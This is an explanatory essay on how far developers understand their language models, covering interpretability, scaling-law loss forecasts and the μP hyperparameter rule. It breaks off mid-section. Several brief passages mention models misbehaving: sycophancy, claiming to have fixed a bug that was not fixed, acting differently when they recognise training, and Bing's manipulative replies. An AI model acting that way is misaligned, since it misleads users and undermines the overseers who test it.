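# Scaling laws, hyperparameter transfer and whether predicting AI models means understanding them

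## What is claimed when developers are said to understand, or not to understand, their models?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each word that might come next, and by repeatedly choosing from those probabilities it can produce an essay, software or one side of a conversation. AI companies can forecast how well a large model will predict text before they train it, and they can work out many of the training settings on much smaller, cheaper models. Yet researchers at these companies say publicly that nobody understands how the models work.

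Developers can be said both to understand and not to understand their models without contradiction, because "understand" can refer to different things. They may understand how to produce a model, how it will score on some measure, what goes on inside it, or what it will do next week. To tell which of these kinds of understanding developers have, one needs to know roughly what they do.

### Training a language model

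A model reads text as tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. It turns the tokens into numbers, does a long chain of simple arithmetic on them, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The result depends on the model's parameters, the numbers that describe the connections inside the network. A large model has billions or even trillions of them. Researchers do not know how to choose good values in advance, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, so they start with random ones. A training algorithm then takes a stretch of text, checks the probability the model gave the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more likely. It repeats this trillions of times.

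The measure of success is the loss, which is the model's average surprise at text it has not seen. The surprise at one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, in units called nats. Suppose the model gave one token a probability of 0.5 and another a probability of 0.01:

- −ln(0.5) ≈ 0.69 nats
- −ln(0.01) ≈ 4.61 nats

The loss over these two tokens is the average of their individual losses, 2.65 nats. A model that always gave the right token about a one-in-fourteen chance would have the same loss. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token correctly with complete certainty would have a loss of zero.

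The nudging follows a rule that fits on one line:

new parameters = old parameters − η × (gradient of the loss)

The gradient is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, so the rule moves the parameters the opposite way. The learning rate, η, sets the size of each step. A person chooses η, or a schedule for it, and training does not adjust it. Such settings are called hyperparameters. Others include the batch size (the number of examples used in each step), the spread of the random starting values, and the width and depth of the network. A bad choice can waste an expensive run, and trying many choices at full scale is too expensive.

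Everything so far concerns pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns from a huge body of general text. If a user gives a pretrained model an instruction, it tends to continue the text as though the instruction were the opening of a document. Samuel Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) describes the two main kinds of post-training that change this. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to match good human demonstrations of a task. In reinforcement learning, they strengthen or weaken particular behaviours according to the preferences of human testers or users. The best-known forecasts concern the loss in pretraining, but the public uses the model after post-training.

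People also ask what a model wants. The question doesn't assume that the model has inner experience if "wants" refers to a disposition, meaning what the model tends to do or pursue across many situations. Bowman gives the example of sycophancy, in which a model answers subjective questions in a way that flatters the user's stated beliefs. If a model does this with many users and on many subjects, it has a disposition to flatter, whether or not it has experiences. Bowman sets aside the debates over consciousness and over words like "know" and "try", arguing that one can judge whether a system is reliable or interpretable without settling them.

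### Grown, not crafted

The best-known argument that developers don't understand their models is that they grow them rather than build them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, devote a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to this idea, and the chapter's online resource, *Grown, Not Crafted*, contrasts AIs with traditional handcrafted software. Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, also says in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a saying he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah. He compares a developer, who picks the network's basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, to someone growing a plant, who picks the species, waters it and puts up a trellis, because neither of them designs the structure that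 results.

The claim that developers do not understand their models means that no person designed the steps by which a trained model produces an answer, and that no one can, in general, work out those steps by inspecting the finished model. A researcher can print out every parameter and record what every component does in response to a prompt, but, as Quanta Magazine puts it, "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation."

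In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another page of the book's online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast developers' understanding of modern AI models with that of older software such as Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have said what every number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence how changing a number would change the play. They would not have included a part without knowing what it did.

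Someone who claims that developers do not understand their models can still accept that they understand the recipe. SE Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, usefully distinguishes the recipe from the result of running it. Somebody had to write down the mathematics of the network, the training rule and the objective, and anyone with the patience can learn them. Gyges can state the equation for gradient descent and can say that a model wrote a poem because he asked for one, but he cannot say what in the matrices produced that poem.

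Researchers know some of what happens inside models. A small field called mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which internal parts and steps produce a given behaviour, and it has had successes. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million "features", combinations of neurons that stand for recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized model. He adds that even a small model may hold a billion or more. Yudkowsky and Soares recount with admiration another case, in which the research lab Transluce looked into why a small model claimed that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Some of the components most active on the word "bigger" had to do with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, and in a calendar or a Bible 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity linked to dates and verses, the model gave the right answer.

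Interpretability research also gives a reason not to rely on a model's explanations of how it works. Gyges describes work suggesting that some models add whole numbers by representing them as positions on a circle or helix and then rotating. When a user asks such a model how it got the sum, it generates a description of carrying the digits in the usual way.

The claim that developers do not understand their models is defensible if it means that they understand little. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, writes that we don't know how AIs think, then corrects this to "we don't know much." Yudkowsky and Soares say that the field has reached less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had. They add that they did not calculate the figure, so it is best read as expressing how far they think the field has to go.

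Amodei goes beyond legibility to prediction, arguing that because we do not understand models' internal mechanisms, we "cannot meaningfully predict" harmful behaviour that developers did not intend. This doesn't follow from the growth metaphor alone, since a gardener who has no idea how a tomato plant works may still know quite well when it will fruit. Whether a model's behaviour can be predicted in a similar way is an important empirical question.

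### The Andreessen Horowitz episode

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against restrictions on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify, in a letter to the US President and later in evidence to the UK Parliament. In both, it responded to the "black box" objection, that nobody can see the logic behind a model's conclusions, by claiming that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The letter's signatories, who included Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen, did not specify the advancements.

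Martin Casado (2023), a general partner at the firm, used nearly the same sentence in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, submitted to a US Senate forum on AI risk on December 6 of that year. He wrote that recent advances by the industry "have now solved this problem". His statement compares open source to peer review, with thousands or millions of people checking each line of code for flaws. That is a fair argument for ordinary software. But very little of what a language model does is in lines of code, which is why the growth claim applies to it and the argument fails. Publishing the parameters lets a million people copy the model and experiment on it, but they still can't read how it works as they could with source code.

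Researchers who worked on the problem rejected the claim. Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false. Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the statement was "clearly incorrect", though he did not much care about the issue. Casado, when pressed, acknowledged that it was not true. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reported these replies, are not neutral about the firm, but Casado's statement to the Senate is on record and worded as they describe. They write that, as far as they know, neither the firm nor any signatory corrected the record with either government.

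Andreessen Horowitz claimed that researchers could now follow the reasoning behind a model's conclusions, and its own people later took the claim back. Nobody involved was discussing whether developers can forecast a training run, so someone could agree with Nanda's rebuke entirely and still hold that developers understand a great deal about their models.

### The case for saying that developers do understand something

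The opposing argument is that repeated, accurate prediction shows understanding. Before an expensive training run, a team writes down the final loss it expects and uses trials with small models to set the learning rate and other hyperparameters. The run finishes close to the prediction. One such success might be luck, but if it happens repeatedly, with models many times larger than any in the trials, the team must know something true about the process: which quantities matter, which hardly do, and how changing one would affect the result. In most of engineering, that would count as understanding. The same team can't explain why the model produced a particular word, but on this view that is a separate question, just as chemists understand gases even though they can't follow each molecule.

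Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) come close to this position but state it more cautiously. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they argue that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging, and they count both the laws that forecast loss and the theory of hyperparameters as evidence for it. They see the central difficulty as complexity, not opacity, because the data, the architecture and the update rule are all explicit, and researchers can record every weight at every step of training. Amodei calls the same systems opaque, but both views are right because they use the word differently. Simon and colleagues mean that every quantity can be measured, while Amodei means that no one can tell from the measurements why the system did what it did.

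They also say that understanding "remains primitive". Developers still train networks by methods they found largely through trial and error, and theory plays little part in daily practice. They compare a law that forecasts loss to the early empirical laws of Kepler or Boyle, which others explained only later. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then on secondment to OpenAI, had already told MIT Technology Review (2024) that people in the field often liken it to physics at the start of the twentieth century, with many experimental results that they do not completely understand.

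Scaling laws are fitted formulas that give a model's loss as a function of its size, data and computing budget. Bowman wrote in 2023 that they allow developers to predict "some coarse-but-useful measures" of how capable a future model will be. Bowman's main example is GPT-4, OpenAI's model of that year. The company fitted a trend to small models that together used about 0.1% of the final model's resources, then extended the trend and accurately predicted a key overall measure of GPT-4's performance. Bowman notes that such precise prediction is unusual in the history of software and helps to explain why companies will spend many millions of dollars on a single training run.

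Bowman also writes that a company training a larger model is buying "a mystery box". It can be confident of getting valuable new abilities, but it doesn't know which ones. GPT-3, released in 2020, could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and its developers appear to have discovered this only after training it. It also did better on hard problems when asked to write out its reasoning, which people found out only months after its wide release. On BIG-Bench, a collection of 202 test tasks, average performance rose with scale, but performance on a single task might improve gradually, jump, stay level, get worse or fluctuate. Bowman wrote that, as of early 2023, no technique could satisfactorily lay out what knowledge, reasoning or goals a model was using when it produced an output.

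Interpretability has advanced since then, as Amodei's essay shows, and so has the forecasting of abilities. But Bowman's division is still a useful way to frame the question, because it makes the answer depend on what one is trying to predict.

### Four things one might predict

The loss is the easiest thing to predict about a model. It is an average over a vast quantity of text similar to the training text, and it doesn't measure any particular ability. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9 nats, the model has become better at predicting text overall, but a developer can't tell from this whether it has got better at chemistry or at light verse.

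Abilities are what a model can do when asked in the right way, such as proving a theorem or finding a flaw in a program. They are hard to predict partly because they are hard to measure, even in an existing model. Bowman observes that a model may fail at a task and then perform it correctly once the user rewords the request, so a single failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. A single success is also weak evidence, since the model may have memorised that example.

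Ordinary behaviour is what a model does by default, and how often, in the situations its developers trained and tested it for. Two models might have the same loss and the same programming skill, but when they fail to fix a bug, one admits it and the other pretends to have fixed it. A forecast of ordinary behaviour would estimate how often a model does each. Post-training strongly influences this behaviour, and a forecast of pretraining loss does not account for post-training.

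Testing helps least in predicting how a model will behave in new situations, unlike any in which its developers trained or tested it. Bowman gives two reasons to expect such behaviour to become more important. More capable models can better recognise the circumstances in which they are trained, so they are more likely to learn to act as expected in those circumstances and differently elsewhere. Also, a model that works as an agent, carrying out long plans with little supervision, will repeatedly face unfamiliar situations created by its own earlier actions. Microsoft tested its Bing chatbot extensively before launching it in 2023, but early users still received bizarre and manipulative replies.

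## How is a model's loss predicted before it is trained?

To predict the loss of a large model, a team first trains a series of smaller ones, each using several times as much compute as the one before. It then fits a curve to their final losses and extends the curve to the size of the large model. Choosing the curve takes some care, but training the small models well enough for their results to be worth fitting turned out to be harder.

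The curve is nearly always a power law, which means that multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by a corresponding factor, whatever the starting point. Suppose that better training could still remove 0.8 nats from a small model's loss, but only 0.56 nats from the loss of a model trained with ten times the compute. The tenfold increase has multiplied the removable loss by 0.7, so two more tenfold increases should reduce it to about 0.39 and then 0.27 nats. On a graph with logarithmic axes, these points lie on a straight line, and researchers forecast the loss of larger models by extending it. They found this pattern in the data before they had an explanation, and they still disagree about why it holds.

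### The 2020 laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, at sizes from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. When a model had plenty of data, its loss depended on its number of parameters, N, in this way:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³. Doubling the size of a model multiplies its loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of data and for compute, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

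They also found that the shape of a network hardly affected its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. This is largely why forecasting is practical, since a team can ignore most details of the design and track a few totals, such as the number of parameters.

One of those totals is compute, which follows from the other two. Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore costs

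C ≈ 6ND

operations. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰.

With a fixed amount of compute, a team must choose between training a larger model on less text and a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any additional compute to make the model larger, with model size N growing as C^0.73 and training data D as C^0.27, where C is compute. For a thousandfold increase in compute, that means a model about 155 times as large trained on only 6.5 times as much text. The field broadly followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing model had 530 billion, but all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

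### The Chinchilla formula

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that all of these models were much too big for their compute budgets. They had trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and used them to estimate in three ways the best split of compute between model size and training data.

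First, they trained models of fixed sizes for several different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine budgets and tried many model sizes on each. The smallest models lacked capacity, and the largest used up the budget before they had read much, so the losses traced out a valley with the best size at the bottom. Third, they fitted a formula to all the final losses:

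L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, and it is above zero because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The exponents α and β set how quickly the penalties shrink as N and D grow, while A and B set their scale. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

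The best split of a budget follows from the formula with a little calculus. Since C = 6ND, the number of tokens must be D = C/(6N), which turns the loss into a function of N alone:

L = E + A·N^−α + B·(6N/C)^β

The minimum is where the slope with respect to N is zero. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying through by N gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The left side is roughly what a 1% increase in model size would save, times a hundred, and the right side is the same for data. At the best split the two are equal, and if they weren't, the team could do better by moving compute from one to the other. Solving for N and D gives

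N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are about equal, both exponents are about one half, and a team with a hundred times the compute should make the model ten times larger and train it on ten times the text. The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with the earlier estimate of 0.73.

Substituting the best split into the formula makes the loss above E a power law in compute alone, proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the published constants, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss above E by about 30%.

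Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by using Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size. The formula gives the following losses for the two models.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens, D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Size penalty, A/N^α | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data penalty, B/D^β | 0.251 | 0.163 |
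| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.03 nats, but its additional training data lowers it by 0.09. Gopher's predicted loss of 1.99 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 7.3 equally likely tokens each time, and Chinchilla's 1.94 to choosing among about 6.9. Gopher had so little data for its size that, on these constants, 1% more data would have reduced its loss about four times as much as 1% more parameters. Even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a predicted loss of 1.941, slightly higher than Chinchilla's 1.937.

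The real Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every category of the Pile, a large public text collection. It also scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. This is good evidence that Gopher was too large, but it doesn't test the formula very precisely. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable large runs. Chinchilla also used a different optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters) and a slightly different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens).

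### How firm are the constants?

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) reconstructed part of the original data and repeated the third method. It found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, that rounding had made the published constants even less accurate, and that the confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. The interval for the model-size exponent ran from 0.454 to 0.455. The new fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

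B is five times its original value, but a larger β mostly offsets the increase. With the new constants, the predicted loss is 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Both are within 0.04 nats of the original predictions, though the gap between the two models is less than half as wide. The claim about the infinitely large model no longer holds, because its predicted loss is now 1.95, lower than Chinchilla's.

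The recommended model size changes more. For Gopher's compute budget, the published constants give about 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens. (Hoffmann and colleagues reported 40 billion parameters, presumably because they used unrounded values.) The refit gives about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, which is almost exactly the model Hoffmann and colleagues built. It also gives the third method an exponent of 0.51, close to those from the other two methods.

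So two sets of constants can give nearly the same loss for any model that someone is likely to train, yet divide that loss differently among its components. The floor, E, differs by 0.13 nats between the fits, more than twice the original gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues say that E should correspond to the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect reader. That may be right, but predicting the total loss accurately is weak evidence that anyone has measured this entropy.

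The formula is also wrong at the extremes. As the amount of data approaches zero, its predicted loss rises without limit, whereas a model that has learned nothing and gives equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8 nats. For a fixed amount of data, the formula always predicts a lower loss for a larger model, but a large enough network trained repeatedly on the same small dataset will start to memorise it and do worse on new text. Hoffmann and colleagues had no evidence about repetition, because all the runs they used stopped before completing one pass through the data. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a rival formula that extrapolates with smaller errors in most of the paper's tests.

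None of this has much weakened the practical rule of training on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the guidance held up. Developers now often break the rule on purpose, because it minimises the cost of training without counting the cost of running the model. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a small model trained well past that ratio is cheaper to run, and a company with many users may save more on running it than the extra training costs.

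### What went wrong in 2020

Kaplan and colleagues measured real trends that fitted their data well, but their advice on how to split compute between model size and training data was wrong. Researchers took about four years to work out why.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate over the course of a run, and much of the improvement in loss comes as the rate falls. Kaplan and colleagues had given all their models the same schedule, which lasted about 130 billion tokens. When they measured a model's loss partway through, the learning rate was still high, so the loss was worse than if the schedule had been planned to end at that point. This made training on less data look less effective than it was.

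Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers, because the trends looked cleaner without it. The table is a small part of a large model but can be nearly all of a tiny one. One of their smallest models, with 2 layers and a width of 128, had about 0.4 million parameters without the table and 6.8 million with it. For their 48-layer model, the table added only about 5%. The larger model is therefore about 3,750 times the size of the smaller one if the table is left out, but about 230 times if it is included. An exponent fitted to counts without the table will make the best model size seem to grow faster than it does. When Pearce and Song restricted the Chinchilla law to small models and left out the embeddings, they got an exponent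 close to 0.73.

Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the error by experiment. They copied the 2020 set-up, including its batch size, its schedule and a parameter count that left out the network's final layer, and obtained nearly the same law that Kaplan and colleagues had found at a fixed batch size. They then corrected the set-up to find what had caused the error. One cause was warmup, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises from zero. The 2020 warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens. By the 20-token rule, a model with 50 million parameters should finish its whole training in 1 billion, so the best short runs would have ended during warmup. At small budgets this favoured even smaller models trained for longer, which made the best size seem to grow too steeply as budgets increased.

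The other causes were not counting the final layer and using the same optimiser settings at every size. Once Porian and colleagues had corrected all three, their results agreed with Chinchilla's. They found that matching the decay schedule to the length of the run, which Hoffmann and colleagues had considered important, was not essential.

These faults all mattered most in the smallest models, and extrapolation magnified them. Still, the effect on the loss was fairly small. If GPT-3's data had behaved like DeepMind's, the refitted formula would predict a loss of 2.01 nats for GPT-3 and 1.99 for a model trained with the same compute but with 53 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. The larger waste of compute came after training, because every user's request ran through a model three times bigger than it needed to be.

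More recent work suggests that tuning small models matters even more than these studies implied. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one of 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of hyperparameters per size, they could see no scaling law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Good hyperparameters were harder to find for small models. About 8% of the combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Once the tuning was thorough, six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable law. That doesn't fit Pearce and Song's explanation very well, although a count can be good enough for predicting loss and still distort the estimate of how to divide compute.

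### Forecasts made in advance

Writing down a large model's predicted loss before its training run finishes is a stronger test than fitting a curve to existing results, which is easy.

OpenAI did this for GPT-4, in the forecast that Bowman cites. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company used a simpler formula than Chinchilla's,

L(C) = aC^b + c

in which c is the floor and b is negative, so that the first term shrinks as compute grows. There is no separate term for size or data, because the small models and the large one followed the same method. The company fitted the formula to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any of its early results. The test text was OpenAI's own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data.

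The report describes the accuracy as high and includes a graph in which GPT-4's loss falls on the predicted curve. It doesn't give the size of the error or any of the fitted constants. OpenAI also published the forecast and the result together, so outsiders cannot check that the forecast came first.

Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, has since removed that difficulty by preregistering its forecasts, or publishing them before the results are known. Its Delphi models range from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations of training compute. The recipe sets model size, data and learning rate for each compute budget, so the largest run requires no new decisions. Some of the models deliberately have too many or too few parameters for their compute budget, because finding the size with the lowest loss requires testing sizes on both sides of it. One spent 3 × 10²⁰ operations on 6.7 billion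 parameters and only 7 billion tokens. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that a law fitted to runs with 300 times less compute predicted the final loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on about 600 billion tokens, to within 0.2%.

Quoting the error as a share of the total loss does make the forecast look more accurate, because the floor makes up most of the loss. It is fairer to compare the error with the predicted drop in loss. With the original Chinchilla constants, 300 times more compute removes well over half of the loss above the floor. For a model that ends near 2 nats, that is a drop of roughly 0.43 nats, while 0.2% of the total is 0.004. Delphi's text and tokenizer are different, so these figures are only a guide, but an error of around 1% of the predicted change is very good.

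The Marin team then trained a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some of the parameters are used for each token. It had 129 billion parameters, with 16 billion active at a time. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the forecast as 2.252, and the run's actual loss was lower. That was good news for the developers, but in a test of the scaling law, a loss below the forecast counts as a miss just as much as a loss above it.

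One can also predict the whole loss curve, not only the final loss. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) rescaled the loss curves of models of different sizes so that each curve's compute and loss both equalled one at the end of training. The rescaled curves coincided. When the learning rate decayed during training, the curves differed less between model sizes than between two runs of a single model from different random starting values.

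The match broke down when Qiu and colleagues scaled the hyperparameters badly, so a team that knows the common curve can check a large run against it during training. A departure suggests that some setting hasn't carried over properly from the small models. However, Qiu and colleagues measured how alike the curves are, not the error of a forecast made in advance.

### Curves for reinforcement learning

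Everything above concerns pretraining. Companies now also use a great deal of compute for reinforcement learning, and until recently they had no comparable way to predict how much that compute would improve a model.

Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one (a GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip). The quantity they predicted was the reward, here essentially the share of problems that the model solves. A share can't exceed 1, so they used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, climbs and levels off. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) writes it like this:

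r(C) = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here r₀ is the reward before training, A is the ceiling that the reward approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. A and B are unrelated to the A and B in the Chinchilla formula. If a model starts at 0.2 with a ceiling of 0.6, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours, its reward will reach 0.4 after 10,000 GPU-hours and about 0.56 after 100,000. Another tenfold increase in compute would add less than 0.04.

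Separating the ceiling from the speed matters when choosing between methods, because a team that compares only the latest scores from short runs may pick a method that leads early and then flattens out. Khatri and colleagues found that letting the model write longer answers, or using larger batches, raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. Using a larger model helped most. With a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, their mixture-of-experts model outperformed a smaller model with 8 billion parameters.

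They then ran their preferred method for 100,000 GPU-hours on the 8-billion-parameter model, and the results closely followed the extrapolated curve. This result is encouraging but more modest than the pretraining forecasts. The curve was fitted to the early part of the same run, while Marin and OpenAI predicted the loss of models that took hundreds or thousands of times more compute than any they had used for the fit. The reward also covers only the kind of problem the model is training on, whereas a pretrained model's loss covers text of every kind.

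### A law holds for one recipe

A scaling law describes how loss varies with a model's size and the amount of training text when nothing else changes. Choshen and colleagues (2025) note in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* that fitting one typically requires models with the same architecture and mix of training text. If the developer changes the kind of text, E changes, because some text is more predictable. A better optimiser or architecture changes the remaining constants. A new tokenizer also changes the loss, because it changes what counts as one prediction.

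Some findings carry over to other data. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a different collection of web pages and on computer code, and again found that model size and data should grow together. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss on text unlike its training data was higher than its loss on text similar to that data by a roughly constant amount, and the two fell together. But the values of the constants depend on the training recipe, so a team that changes the recipe has to fit them again.

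Testing a new recipe on small models can also mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help little or even hurt in small runs, and become valuable only with a lot of compute. In his example, which uses invented numbers, the mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A team that tested such a design only on small models might well drop it.

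Recipes have been changing quickly. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same body of its own code. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposed that AI companies use this measure to agree on limits that none would cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. (Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss: e raised to the power of the loss.) Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have predicted far too small a fall. A scaling law avoids this error because it doesn't predict the loss by date. But it gives the loss only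 for a certain amount of compute and a certain recipe, and can't predict which recipe the company will have next year.

Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to a summary by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he argues that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability, so a training run's total compute is now a much poorer guide to a model's strength than its loss. He adds that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world at the time, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

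The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company has released, and to 0.225 for an unreleased model of November 2026. These numbers can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94 or OpenAI's figures. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that different tokenizers and datasets give different scores, so only changes within one company's series mean much.

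Kaplan has doubts about using the loss as a limit. A company could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how the learning rate decays at the end of pretraining, because customers don't pay for a low loss. A limit on pretraining alone might also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, whose effects the pretraining loss doesn't measure. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, all had a pretraining loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the company's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

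## How can settings tuned on a small model work on a large one?

A loss forecast holds only if developers train the large model as well as they trained the small ones. But searching for its hyperparameters as thoroughly as Lourie and colleagues did with their small models would be too expensive. Developers would like to find good settings on a small model and reuse them on the large one, but in a network set up in the usual way, the best settings change as the network gets larger.

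The learning rate is the hardest setting to carry over from a small model to a large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained a small image classifier at widths from 256 to 8,192, trying a range of learning rates at each. Width is the number of values each layer passes to the next. The best rate shifted by about a factor of ten across those widths. When the widest network used the rate that was best for the narrowest, it did very badly or its training diverged, meaning the loss shot up and never recovered. Transformers had the same problem.

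Their remedy is the maximal update parametrization, or μP, which Yang and Hu had introduced a year earlier. A parametrization is a set of rules for how a model's starting weights and learning rates should depend on its size. (A weight is a parameter that multiplies one of a layer's inputs.) The central rule of μP follows from a short calculation.

### The calculation for one layer

Take a hidden layer of width n. It receives n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, each of size about 1, and computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum:

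y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Before training, the weights are random, with mean zero and variance σ². The terms in the sum are as likely to be negative as positive, so they mostly cancel, and y has a variance of about nσ². For y to stay near 1 in size at every width, σ² must be 1/n. With a larger variance, the outputs would grow from layer to layer until they overflowed, and with a smaller one they would shrink toward zero.

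Now consider one training step. Language models usually learn with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. As a result, every weight moves by about η, the learning rate, whether its gradient is large or small. But the direction of the move is not random. If a larger y would reduce the loss, Adam raises the weights whose inputs are positive and lowers those whose inputs are negative. Each of these changes pushes y upwards, so nothing cancels:

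Δy ≈ η|x₁| + η|x₂| + … + η|xₙ| ≈ ηn

If Δy is to be the same at every width, η must be proportional to 1/n.

The starting weights are random and partly cancel when added, so their sum is about √n times the size of one weight, while the changes don't cancel and add up to n times the size of one change. This is why a learning rate that suits a narrow network is too high for a wide one. Suppose 0.001 is a good rate at width 256 (an invented figure) and a developer then builds the same network 32 times as wide.

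| | Width 256 | Width 8,192, same rate | Width 8,192, μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical starting weight, 1/√n | 0.0625 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Learning rate, η | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000031 |
| Change in output per step, ηn | 0.26 | 8.2 | 0.26 |
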